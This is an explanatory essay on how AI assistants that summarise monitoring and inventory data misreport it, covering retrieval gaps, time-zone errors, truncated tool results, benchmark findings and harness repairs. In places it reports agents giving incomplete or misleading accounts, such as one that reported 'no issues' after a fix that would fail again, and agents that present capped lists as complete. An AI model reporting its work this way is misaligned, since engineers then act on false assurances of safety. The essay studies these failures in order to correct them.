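# Why AI systems that summarise retrieved data can still misreport it: errors of retrieval, correlation and explanation

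## How an AI assistant turns monitoring and inventory data into an answer

Organisations that run large computer systems keep a lot of data about them, including measurements, error messages, and lists of machines and the software on each one. The data usually sit in several databases, and engineers have traditionally written queries by hand to get answers from them. AI assistants can now do much of this work. Such an assistant is a language model (a program that reads and generates text) that chooses which databases to query, reads the results and writes a report. Engineers ask it, for example, why a website is failing or which machines need a security update.

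The reports can be wrong even when every sentence in them is based on real data. To understand how this happens, readers need to know something about what the data are and how they reach the model.

### Telemetry and inventories

Telemetry is the data that running systems emit about themselves. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from a widely used open-source project for collecting such data, describes its main forms. Metrics are numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail or how busy a processor is. Logs are timestamped messages, such as a record that a server began to handle a request for its home page at 13:26:23. A trace records what happened at each step as one request passed through several services. For a web page, these might include a gateway, a backend service and a database. An engineer with a failing website often needs all three forms. A metric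 can show that errors rose at nine o'clock without showing where, a trace can show which service the requests got stuck in, and the reason may appear only in a log message.

*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), guidance for operators of industrial systems from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an asset inventory as an organised, regularly updated list of an organisation's systems, hardware and software. Many inventories also record who owns each machine. Inventories matter because telemetry covers only what is sending data. A server that stops sending data disappears from the metrics, but it should still be in the inventory.

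### Tool calls, the harness and the context window

A language model produces text and cannot open a database by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does that. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the harness as the scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent, the usual term for a model that acts through tools.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the same cycle works for monitoring data. The harness sends the model the user's question, along with instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to an outside system, such as a database query or a log search. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back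 to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

The text grows with every round, but it has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, potentially enough to fill the window. When the text passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. A harness can also keep results out of the window from the start. In Anthropic's example, the model needs one column of a large table. It can write a short program to extract that column, and only the program's output enters the window. This saves money and can improve accuracy, but the model may then write its answer from much less text than the queries returned. The queries themselves usually return only a small part of the data the organisation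 holds.

### From the question to the report

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes one such assistant. Sachin Malhotra, an engineer at the company, was on call one evening when a colleague wrote that roughly 44 automated tests on a new service weren't running. Malhotra asked Claude, which has access to the team's monitoring tools. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that enables a feature without a new release), and that it would be safe to turn the flag off again. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. That check provides some evidence that the flag caused the failure, since the timing alone showed only that the two coincided. This is the developer's own account of its product, and Malhotra adds that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time.

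A request that also needs inventory data takes a few more steps. For example, an engineer might ask why customers have been unable to pay since nine o'clock and which team should fix it.

The assistant has to decide where to look. The experimental agents in *Between Promise and Pain* (Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues, 2025) had functions such as get_logs, get_metrics and get_traces, and could also run shell commands. Anthropic's on-call assistant has more sources to choose from, including dashboards, a log store, an alerting service, the code repository and the team's chat channels. Its coordinating agent sends subordinate agents to investigate these sources, then combines their findings into one situation report. The coordinating agent may therefore be working from other agents' accounts of the data.

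The assistant then writes its queries. For the payment problem, it might request all error messages from the checkout service between 8:45 and 9:30, up to 500 lines. The choice of service, the time window and the line limit each exclude some data, and the assistant has to set them before it has seen any.

The assistant then uses the results to choose its next query. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model reasons, issues a tool call, reads the result and reasons again. They also tested agents that write a plan first and adjust it as results arrive. In the payment case, if the checkout logs were full of timeouts on calls to a payment service, the assistant would query that service next with either approach.

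To find out which team should act, the assistant must match the telemetry to the inventory. It needs a join key, an identifier for the same thing in both systems, but the two systems may use different names. The logs might contain "pay-api-7" while the inventory lists both "Payments API, production" and "Payments API, legacy". If the assistant picks the wrong row, the report may name a real team that has nothing to do with the fault.

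To explain why something failed, an assistant has to find the component and fault that started the failure, as distinct from its symptoms. Engineers call this root cause analysis. Riddell and colleagues explain that it is hard because one failure can cascade through many components, and the symptoms may appear far from their origin. The payment service may be timing out because its database has no free connections, and the database may have none because somebody launched a badly written query at 8:55. An agent that stops investigating too early can fix a symptom and miss the fault. In one of the runs by Cornacchia and colleagues, an agent found that a service had no running copies, started one, and reported no issues to the user. The configuration file still set the number of copies to zero, so the service would fail again at the next restart.

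Finally, the assistant writes its report, which can be elaborate. In *A tale of two incident responses* (2026), the monitoring company Grafana Labs shows a report from its own assistant with a root cause, contributing factors, recommended steps, a trail of evidence and a confidence score of 0.91. But the basic loop ends whenever the model stops issuing tool calls, without checking whether it has looked at enough data. The run does leave a record of the model's messages, its queries and the results. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use such records in *Beyond Fault Localization* to study how agents reach a diagnosis, and point out that the same correct diagnosis can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone who reads only the final answer often can't tell how strong the evidence was.

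### Unfaithful reports and incomplete ones

A report can contradict the data the model received, for example by giving 400 errors when the log search returned 40. It can also match that data and still be wrong because the data were incomplete. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar distinction for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It found that some errors arise because the model fails to use its context, and others because the context doesn't contain enough to answer the question. Checking a report against the data the model received can catch the wrong error count, but it can't reveal that a record was missing from that data.

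Suppose an inventory lists 400 servers. A security scanner has examined 340 of them and found that 50 run a version of a program with a known vulnerability. An engineer asks the assistant which servers are affected. It answers "17 servers are affected", and all 17 exist and run the vulnerable version.

| Group of servers | Number |
|---|---|
| Scanned, vulnerable, in the answer | 17 |
| Scanned, vulnerable, missing from the answer | 33 |
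| Scanned, not running the vulnerable version | 290 |
| Not scanned | 60 |
| Total in the inventory | 400 |

A gap between the inventory and the scan is common. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a 2022 directive to US federal civilian agencies, treats finding the machines on a network and checking them for vulnerabilities as separate activities, with the first due every 7 days and the second every 14. In its guidance, CISA accepts that scans of large networks sometimes won't finish in 14 days and asks agencies to submit whatever results they have. The inventory can have gaps too, since machines sometimes disappear from the management tools that feed it. For simplicity, the example assumes that the list of 400 is complete and that the scanner makes no mistakes.

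Faithfulness is the degree to which the data the model received support a report's claims. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) expresses it as a fraction:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

The paper presents this as a target and leaves the details to whoever builds the grader. That person must decide what counts as a claim, how closely numbers have to match, and how to treat claims that nobody can settle. The grader has to check that the data support each claim, not just that they contain the same names and numbers. If a report states that an account exceeded its limit, the grader has to confirm that the balance was above the limit, in the same units and at the right time.

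In the server example, suppose the model received the records for all 17 servers. Each of the 17 claims that a particular server is affected then has support, so faithfulness on those claims is 100%. Judging whether the total is faithful requires knowing what else the model received. The sentence "17 servers are affected" matches the data if the model received only those 17 vulnerable records, but, read as a total, it contradicts the data if the model received all 50.

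Completeness is the share of the facts a correct answer needs that the report contains. Counting only the servers that the scanner found vulnerable, the answer has 17 of 50, or 34%. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, uses a piece of arithmetic that helps to break such a figure down. The study is about a small model that writes research briefs with citations, and it splits the share of the right papers that the model cites into two factors: the share that the search retrieved, and the share of those that the model went on to cite. Applied to the servers, this gives

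completeness = (vulnerable servers that reached the model ÷ 50) × (servers in the answer ÷ vulnerable servers that reached the model)

The share of the 50 records that appears in the answer is the share that reached the model multiplied by the share of those that it reported. If only 17 records reached the model and it reported them all, the product is 0.34 × 1. If all 50 reached it and it left out 33, the product is 1 × 0.34. If 34 reached it and it reported half of them, the product is 0.68 × 0.5. The product is 34% in all three cases, and the engineer sees the same answer.

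Faithfulness can also improve without completeness improving, as Chaganti's experiment shows. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of 400, the share of its cited claims that the cited paper supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the share of the right papers that it cited stayed at about 0.40. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, so its scores are a poor guide to how well the best assistants perform, but the pattern is what one would expect if the two measures depend on different steps.

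The figure of 50 counts only the vulnerable servers that the scanner found. Coverage is the share of the systems, records and time in question that was actually examined. The scanner examined 340 of the 400 servers, so its coverage is 85%. If the assistant relies on the scan, its coverage can be no higher and may well be lower. The true number of vulnerable servers could be anything from 50 to 110. If the unscanned servers were like the rest, about nine more would be vulnerable, but there is no particular reason to assume this. Machines that a scanner has trouble reaching may also be the ones that miss their updates.

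Coverage is difficult to judge from the retrieved data alone. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and a list of 17 vulnerable servers would probably meet that standard. Spotting the gap requires an independent list of what should be there. Zhu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClaimReceipt* that no single record of an AI experiment can show that the set of records is complete, so somebody has to fix the expected set before the results come in. They committed to a list of 30 runs in advance, then withheld one run's final record, and their checking program returned a verdict of inconclusive coverage. In the server example, the inventory of 400 serves as the expected set.

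Coverage also determines what a server's absence from the answer means. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if the phrase is missing from a complete index of the main track only, because the question was about all tracks. A "no" needs complete evidence that covers everything the question asks about.

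Like that main-track index, the scan is complete for what it covers, but it covers only 340 of the 400 servers in the question. It can rule out the vulnerable version on 290 servers, but it provides no information about the 60 that weren't scanned. An engineer who takes the assistant's 17 as the full list will treat the remaining 383 servers as safe, including 33 that the scanner found vulnerable. A better answer from the same data would be that 50 of the 340 scanned servers run the vulnerable version and that the state of the other 60 is unknown.

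## Choosing sources, time windows and queries

An assistant can make mistakes before any data come back. Suppose again that customers can't pay because somebody launched a badly written query at 8:55, which used up the payment database's connections. The assistant might never query the database. It might look only at metrics when the explanation is in a log message. It might request data from 9:00 onwards and miss the launch, or request the right hours in the wrong time zone. Or it might write code that counts all requests when it meant to count only failed ones. The queries it does run still work normally and return real data, so the report may look fine.

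### The OpenRCA benchmark

Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 335 failures in a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with 68.5 GB of metrics, logs and traces. Each question gives a half-hour window and asks for one or more of three things: the component where the failure started, the time it began and the reason. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right, with the time accurate to within a minute. Three engineers removed the cases in which the telemetry didn't reveal the cause, so a wrong answer usually means the agent missed or misread something.

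In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) put half an hour of this telemetry at roughly 2 GB, which is far too much for a context window. Xu and colleagues' RCA-agent therefore splits the work between two language-model agents. The Controller chooses what to examine and writes instructions in plain language. The Executor turns them into Python code, runs the code on the telemetry and returns the results to the Controller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that Xu and colleagues tried, solved 11.34% of the cases using RCA-agent.

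### Twelve kinds of error in 1,675 runs

To find out why the scores were so low, Kim, Park and colleagues ran the same agent on all 335 cases with five models from 2025 (*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, 2026). The 1,675 runs averaged about 11 steps each. The agent got 3.9% of the cases fully right with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.7% with Solar Pro 2, 6.9% with GPT-OSS 120B, 8.4% with GPT-5 mini and 12.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

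There were too many runs to read by hand, so the researchers had another AI agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5, read them first and describe any problems it found. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 12 types of problem and wrote a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant metric or component. Claude Code then went through the runs again with these questions, and people verified every classification. The paper gives no rate of agreement between independent checkers, which matters more for a question like "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?" than for one about whether a program crashed.

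| Error | How often | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the data | 71.2% of runs | 66.9–79.5% |
| Skipped relevant metrics or components | 63.9% of runs | 53.7–73.5% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% of runs | 34.2–45.4% |
| Wrote code that didn't run correctly | 27.2% of runs | 1.8–65.5% |
| Relied on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% of runs | 12.2–39.3% |
| Analysed the wrong time | 23.3% of runs | 14.0–33.9% |
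| Didn't check a finding against another source | 18.6% of runs | 11.9–35.4% |
| Code didn't match the instruction | 18.8% of steps examined | 0.5–25.5% |
| Repeated an approach that had failed | 8.3% of steps examined | 0–17.6% |
| Controller misunderstood what a result represented | 3.4% of steps examined | 0–6.4% |
| Ran out of steps | 4.1% of runs | 0–10.4% |
| Ran out of memory | 2 of 41 bank cases | not given |

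A run could contain several of these errors, and the rates don't show which one led to the wrong answer. The most common error, misreading, happens after the data have been retrieved. But in well over half of the runs, the agents also made mistakes in choosing what to fetch.

### Sources never offered and sources not chosen

Although the prompt listed possible components and families of metrics, the agents ignored whole families, for example by examining processor metrics and never querying network metrics. Agents that relied on one kind of telemetry usually relied on metrics, although logs and traces were available for every case. Their instructions may have encouraged this. Xu and colleagues told the Controller to analyse metrics first, then traces, then logs, so an agent could stop once it found an apparent answer in the metrics. Gopal and Krishnan ran the same agent with a newer model,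 GPT-5.2, and it still often left files unexamined and settled on the first anomaly it detected.

In other systems, the model cannot choose its sources. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how several agents, all using GPT-6 Luna, diagnosed the same failure. In an online shop, the service that tracks stock had become unreachable, so calls to it from the shopping-cart service failed. The stock service reported no errors because no requests were reaching it. The best evidence was in the cart service's logs, where one message about refused connections appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. An agent that wrote its own database queries searched the logs for errors, found the refused connections and identified the stock service as the cause. Another agent, Flow-of-Action, follows written procedures. It picked a general-purpose procedure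 that had no step for reading logs, and wrongly identified the cart service as the cause.

This is one case, and it is a little unfair to Flow-of-Action. The original design learns the type of fault from the alert, but Bi and colleagues withheld this information because it would have given away the answer. Over all 12 cases from the same dataset, Flow-of-Action did better than any other method. Still, the model could not have found a log line that the procedure never fetched, however well it reasoned.

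If the harness never offered a source, somebody has to change the harness, but if the model passed over an available source, the model needs better guidance or the harness has to check its choices. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) measures both problems, using ordinary databases rather than monitoring data. Each of its 815 requests comes with a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases, and most requests need several databases.

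With a catalogue that large, a search program often selects a shortlist for the model. A shortlist of 50 contained 93.83% of the required databases on average, but it contained all of them for only 86.50% of the requests. With a shortlist of 10, the figure fell to 57.18%. The more sources an answer needs, the more likely the search is to miss at least one. If it has a 94% chance of finding each of three databases, independently of the others, it finds all three only 83% of the time.

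Luo and colleagues then tested how well agents chose databases. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and could search and inspect the catalogue repeatedly, selected exactly the right set of databases for 60.55% of the requests. The same model managed 23.74% when it had to choose from a fixed set of evidence. Letting the agent search helped a great deal, but it still got the set wrong about four times in ten. The difference between the two scores doesn't show how many errors came from poor choices, because the agent could search beyond any one shortlist and because the score also counts an unnecessary database as an error.

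Sometimes the request is ambiguous. In 105 of the tasks, the right databases depended on what the user meant. When the agents could ask one question and get a simulated answer, the share of these tasks in which they chose exactly the right set of databases rose from 18–20% to 58–61%. An engineer who asks which servers are affected may mean all servers or only those that serve customers, and an assistant that guesses may query the wrong inventory.

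Shortlists cause the same problem in monitoring. DecompRCA, one of the methods that Bi and colleagues tested, narrows the possible causes of each failure to at most 15 before it consults a model. The true cause was on the list in only 57.8% of their 90 cases, so even a perfect model could have done no better.

### Time windows and time zones

Kim and colleagues traced most of the timestamp errors to time zones. These mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose an engineer in Beijing asks about a failure between 9:00 and 9:30, and the assistant's code treats those times as UTC, the international reference time. Beijing is eight hours ahead, so the query returns data from 17:00 to 17:30 local time. By then the system may be working normally, and the assistant may accurately report that it found no errors in the data, or it may find a different fault and report that as the cause.

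An AI system can get a failure's start time wrong even when it is given the correct window. Gopal and Krishnan gave every system the right half hour for each failure, and for their own agent they also extracted the unusual readings in advance. The agent's five-step procedure included an instruction to favour whichever anomaly started earliest, a plausible rule because causes come before effects. On 78 cases from one part of the online market, 53% of the start times the agent gave fell on the edge of the window, and the median error was 700 seconds. When the researchers deleted that one instruction, the share at the edge fell to 15%, the median error fell to 34 seconds, and the number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19.

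Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first readings in a window often still show the previous fault, so the earliest anomaly is left over from that fault. They haven't tested this, and the comparison used only one run of each version. If they are right, an assistant should also fetch some data from before the window, so that it can tell whether an anomaly began at 9:00 or was already there at 8:45.

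In all these tests, someone had already worked out roughly when the failure happened. A user who writes "the site has been slow since this morning" leaves the assistant to find the time window itself, and OpenRCA scores don't measure how well it would do that.

### Code that computes something else

Some code runs without crashing but calculates something other than what the Controller requested. This is more troublesome than a crash, which at least produces an error message, and Kim and colleagues found it in 18.8% of the steps they examined. For example, the Controller might instruct the Executor to calculate the share of checkout requests that failed each minute, and the Executor might count error messages instead. One failed request can produce several messages, so the count could double while the share of failures stays the same. The Controller receives only a summary in words, not the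 code, so it can't detect the substitution.

Code can also do what the agent intended and still measure the wrong thing. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating slow responses in the telecom system. It found the right period but blamed a network-error counter because that counter had jumped the most. The counter was always noisy when the system was busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated environment for running a program), where the change was smaller in absolute terms but started from almost nothing.

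In the shop failure, the important change was a collapse in the stock service's request count. Two of the statistical methods that Bi and colleagues tried rank metrics by how far they rise above normal. One of these methods, NSigma, ranked the request count 372nd out of 373. An assistant that queries for "the metrics that increased most" would also miss it.

### What happened when researchers tried repairs

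Kim and colleagues first changed the Controller's prompt. One version made the Controller state a hypothesis for each family of metrics, and another described the common errors and told it to avoid them. They tried both on 70 bank cases with Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest-scoring model. With the first version, the agent considered metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but misread the results about as often as before. With the second, it acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but made the same mistakes. The agent did not find noticeably more root causes with either version.

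The researchers conclude that misreading is a structural property of how models generate text and that prompts can't fix it. That is a lot to infer from 70 cases and the weakest of five models. The experiment does show that getting an agent to look at more data doesn't guarantee better answers.

Their other fix was to give the two agents more of each other's work. The Executor returned its code and complete output, including error messages, along with its summary. It received the Controller's full analysis, part of the previous output and the overall goal. Communication errors fell in all four models they tested, by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. This makes sense, because a Controller that can read the code can detect when it doesn't match the instruction. Each step used about 25% more text, but the agents needed fewer steps, and the runs took 22% less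 time.

The effect on the answers was much smaller. On the bank cases used for this test, GPT-5 mini went from 0 fully correct answers to 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 to 3 and Solar Pro 2 from 2 to 3. The percentages in the paper imply 41 cases per model, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the model or the harness is to blame

All five models misread data and skipped sources in more than half of their runs. Because the models shared a harness, Kim and colleagues inferred that these errors come from the harness rather than the limits of individual models. The inference is weak, because models of the same generation can also share weaknesses. Their figures for other errors also vary widely between models, even with the same harness. For example, code failed in 65.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

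A better test keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. In February 2026, Anthropic ran the original OpenRCA harness on all 335 cases with three models for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. Changing only the model made a large difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 12.9% of cases, Opus 4.5 solving 26.9% and Opus 4.6 solving 34.9%.

One can also keep the model and change the harness. Huang and colleagues compared RCA-agent with general-purpose programming agents that had no special design for finding faults. They used the last fifth of each system's cases and averaged the scores over the three systems. Bi and colleagues made a similar comparison on their 90 cases from eight public datasets, only 14 of which come from OpenRCA. Scores in the second comparison are higher partly because an agent only has to name the right component.

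| Study | Model | RCA-agent | General programming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 31.8% | 44.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| Bi and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 32.2% | 68.9% |
| Bi and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.3% | 85.6% |

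The general agent is Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex for the other models. It scores clearly higher than the specialised one in four of the six comparisons, so Kim and colleagues were right that the harness matters. But the model matters too. Replacing Luna with Flash nearly doubled RCA-agent's score, and with DeepSeek-V4 the general agent did worse than the specialised one. A builder can't tell from one study whether changing the model or the harness will help more in a given system. None of these later studies counted the 12 errors again, so they don't show which have become rarer.

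OpenRCA scores have risen well above the 11.34% of early 2025. The highest scores in these studies come from a harness by Huang and colleagues that learns from earlier failures in the same system, after a person has supplied their true causes. With GPT-5.5, it got 72.7% of the telecom cases, 64.2% of the bank cases and 37.1% of the market cases fully right, or 58% on average. Without that experience, the same model in Codex got about 45%. Huang and colleagues left out the most expensive models, so the best systems available now could well do better. In these results, though, an agent new to a system gets at least one requested item wrong in more than half of the cases.

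### What a builder can do

A builder can give the harness a checklist of sources and have it refuse a final answer until the assistant has queried each one or given a reason for skipping it. The checklist should probably leave the order of work and the reasoning to the model. When Gopal and Krishnan removed their whole five-step procedure, the number of cases solved in that part of the market rose from 11 to 22 out of 78, although the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Bi and colleagues also found that agents with prescribed steps did worse than agents without them, but they didn't test any one agent with its steps removed. Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures to the model as optional guidance.

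How long the checklist should be depends on the question. An assistant can find the cause of a failure without checking every component. When Bi and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, the agent queried 12% of the components instead of 16%, and its accuracy rose by 18 points. But to find which servers run a vulnerable program, the checklist has to cover the whole inventory, because an answer that skips 88% of the servers is useless.

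Time handling is easier to fix, and there is little reason to leave it to the model. Kim and colleagues recommend dealing with time zones when preparing the data instead of explaining them in the prompt. Bi and colleagues converted all their telemetry to UTC before giving it to any agent. In a live system, the harness can convert timestamps to UTC, require a time zone with every query, return the exact period each result covers, and add a margin before the requested window by default.

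Finally, the harness can record what the assistant didn't query. Because it runs every tool call, it can list the systems, kinds of telemetry and periods the calls covered and compare them with the inventory and the available sources. This is more reliable than asking the model what it left out. It is straightforward when each call names its source, but harder when an agent such as Codex writes programs that open many files at once, because the harness then has to track the files too. None of these studies tested whether such a record improves decisions, but producing one adds little overhead. In the payment example, the record might show that the assistant queried no logs from the payment database and nothing from before 9:00, so the engineer would know where to look next.

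## Results cut short before the model reads them

A correct query can still leave the model with only part of the result. Suppose the assistant queries the vulnerability scanner for every server that runs the vulnerable program. The scanner has found 50, but it returns 25 records per page and the assistant retrieves only one page, so half of the affected servers are missing from the data the model reads.

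In the completeness formula, the share that reached the model is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. The final answer named only 17 servers, so the assistant lost eight more when it matched records and wrote the report. That makes the second factor 17 ÷ 25, or 0.68, and the product is again 34%.

### Pages, caps and character limits

Most data services return long lists in pages. A response contains the first 25 or 100 records and usually a cursor, a marker that the client sends back to get the next page. Some searches instead return at most a fixed number of records, say five, and the only way to see others is to search again with narrower terms. A harness can also truncate the result by turning it into text, keeping the first, say, 6,000 characters and discarding the rest.

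Tools have good reason to cut results short. Wood's *Designing MCP tools for agents* describes building a server that gives AI agents access to data from the monitoring company Datadog (MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools). Early versions sometimes returned thousands of log records, and agents filled their context windows and lost track of the task. Limiting the number of records didn't solve this, because log messages can range from 100 characters to a million. Datadog's server now ends each page after a certain amount of text and returns a cursor for fetching the next page.

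A cursor helps only if the assistant uses it. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from one piece of software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. For two of its tools, 37% and 28% of calls returned more than 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), which was too much for one response. No agent in the logs asked for the second part. The researchers haven't confirmed this finding in other software.

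Better ordering did not significantly change any model's accuracy in a test where five models had to pick the file that needed changing from a list of candidates. The better ranking put the right file first in about 70% of the lists instead of 50%, but the models could find the file anywhere in the list. Ordering is even less use to an engineer who needs all 50 servers when the results have room for only 25.

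### How a fixed-length cut deletes whole fields

Tools often return data as JSON, a text format that gives each piece of data a label and uses brackets to mark where lists begin and end. Suppose the scanner's result contains two lists, in this order:

```
{"vulnerable": [25 servers], "not_scanned": [60 servers]}
```

If each record takes 240 characters, the first list takes about 6,000 characters and the second 14,400. A harness that keeps only the first 6,000 characters keeps nearly all of the first list and deletes the entire second list, including its label, so the model has no sign that any servers went unscanned. The cut also removes the closing brackets, which makes the text invalid JSON, and the total or next-page cursor if either comes at the end. Because a tool usually lists its fields in the same order, the same field goes missing whenever the result is long.

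*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this loss in the researchers' own agent. The agent searches kernel traces, which record events in the core of the Linux operating system, for the causes of deliberately introduced faults. Over 720 runs, its tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut short 3,827 of them, about a third, and all of those became invalid JSON.

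Some of the cut results contained two lists of containers. The list that came first in the text reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, and the other in 4.7%. The cuts were not due to lack of space, since the largest prompt in any run had about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of the model's context window.

The position of a list mattered because the two lists held evidence of different faults. Evidence of faults that started a new process during the recording was in the early list, while evidence of faults in containers that were already running was only in the late one. On the two applications the researchers tested, the agent found the culprit in 40 to 55 of 60 cases of the first type and 0 to 24 of 60 of the second. They had previously blamed the gap on the limits of kernel traces. The delivery figures suggest that their harness was partly responsible, but faults in running containers may also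 be harder to diagnose.

A test applied two rules for shortening results to each of 864 stored results from 31 runs. The original rule kept the first 6,000 characters, and a repaired rule removed whole records. Every result over the limit became invalid under the original rule, and none did under the repaired one. The original rule broke listings most often, including 50% of the results that listed processes, but only 1% of small summaries. It affected 2.5% of all calls in this set, so a developer who spot-checked a few results would probably miss the problem.

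The original rule was also applied to a recording from a real deployment of 21 containers, one of which was short of processor time. It cut the 33,370-character listing, keeping 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which contained the evidence.

Other harnesses have similar rules. Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven agent frameworks, which developers use to build harnesses. One, langchain-core, keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and another, smolagents, deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output at all, so it can fill up the context window. The researchers found only one framework with a rule that removes whole lines and adds a notice that lines were removed.

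### Extra work before wrong answers

To test whether the cut causes wrong answers, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then put its defects back one at a time, keeping the model, tools and task the same. The main comparison used recordings in which the faulty process started partway through. In one version, they cut the results and reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut deleted the list containing the faulty process. In another, they reversed the order without cutting anything.

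| Harness | Correct | Tool calls (median) | Results cut (median) | Computations (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 |
| Fixed-length cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 |

Accuracy didn't fall when results were cut short. The agent recorded a median of 11 findings either way, but it ran up to twice as many computations to get them when results were cut.

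The researchers had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the culprit would no longer appear in any listing. It did disappear from the listings, but the agent still found it every time. The culprit was the busiest process in the recording, with 14% of all events, so it was near the top of every table the agent sorted by activity and wasn't cut off.

From this they derived the rule that a cut does harm only where the agent has no other way to find the answer, and that the harm appears as extra work before it appears as errors. By this rule, cuts are a particular problem for inventory questions. An overloaded server leaves signs in metrics, logs and traces, so an assistant that loses one listing can still find it, but a server running an old version of a program may appear in only one scan record.

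Sehgal and colleagues arrived at the rule after their prediction failed, so it needs a separate test. The closest they have is a set of new runs on the recording from the real deployment. The culprit was hard to spot in that recording because it was one of five similar containers, each with about 1.4% of the events. With the repaired harness, the agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs. When results were cut short, it did so in 0 of 5 runs, each of which contained 10 to 14 broken results.

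The difference is in the expected direction but could be luck. If the cut made no difference, all three correct runs would still fall in the repaired group about one time in eight. All 11 runs also used the same recording, and the three failures with the repaired harness had nothing to do with missing data. The researchers say they don't yet know whether the cut caused the accuracy gap in the 720 runs. To find out, they propose using an inconspicuous fault that the repaired agent is known to solve and changing only how the results reach the model. They have tested only one model in one harness, which they wrote themselves.

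### When a worker reports nothing

Evidence can also disappear between agents. The agent in this study divides an investigation among workers, each with a limited number of steps, and a later stage writes the verdict from whatever they hand over. In one set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly the step limit, and 98 handed over nothing. The harness let each worker decide whether to pass anything on, and the system treated a missing handover as "nothing found".

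A worker that returns nothing may have searched everything without finding anything, run out of steps, or found something and not passed it on. If someone asks which servers are affected and the worker for one data centre returns nothing, the report may present that data centre as safe. The repaired harness passes on results automatically. A harness could also make every worker return a list of what it searched and whether it finished. This would be useful in any system where one agent combines the findings of others, as Anthropic's on-call assistant does.

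### Capped lists and the strongest models

Better models haven't fully solved the problem. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of them, whereas the best agent of early 2024 had completed 43% of an earlier version. Many of the search tools return at most five results, a limit included in their descriptions. Even so, frontier models occasionally treat an incomplete list of five calendar events as complete and answer from it.

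Styles and Miller don't say how often this happens. It can't be common for the best model, which has a 97.7% success rate, but the benchmark may understate the risk for reports. It grades agents by the changes they make to the databases, so it can't score requests for information alone. Its calendar also has only 300 events, far fewer than a real workplace would have.

Some tasks were impossible under the cap, no matter how careful the model was. One type required the agent to assign work to the person with the fewest tasks, but the task search returned only five results and no tool listed all the people. Styles and Miller raised the search limit to 200.

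### Whole records, notices and totals

The simplest fix is to cut the result between records instead of in the middle of one. The result stays valid, and the harness can keep some records from every list. But records are still missing, and a short, intact list looks more complete than a broken one, so the model also needs a notice that more records exist.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such notices. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match that name. The agent should find out which one the user means before cancelling. The researchers ran 16 tasks of this kind and measured how often agents acted without asking.

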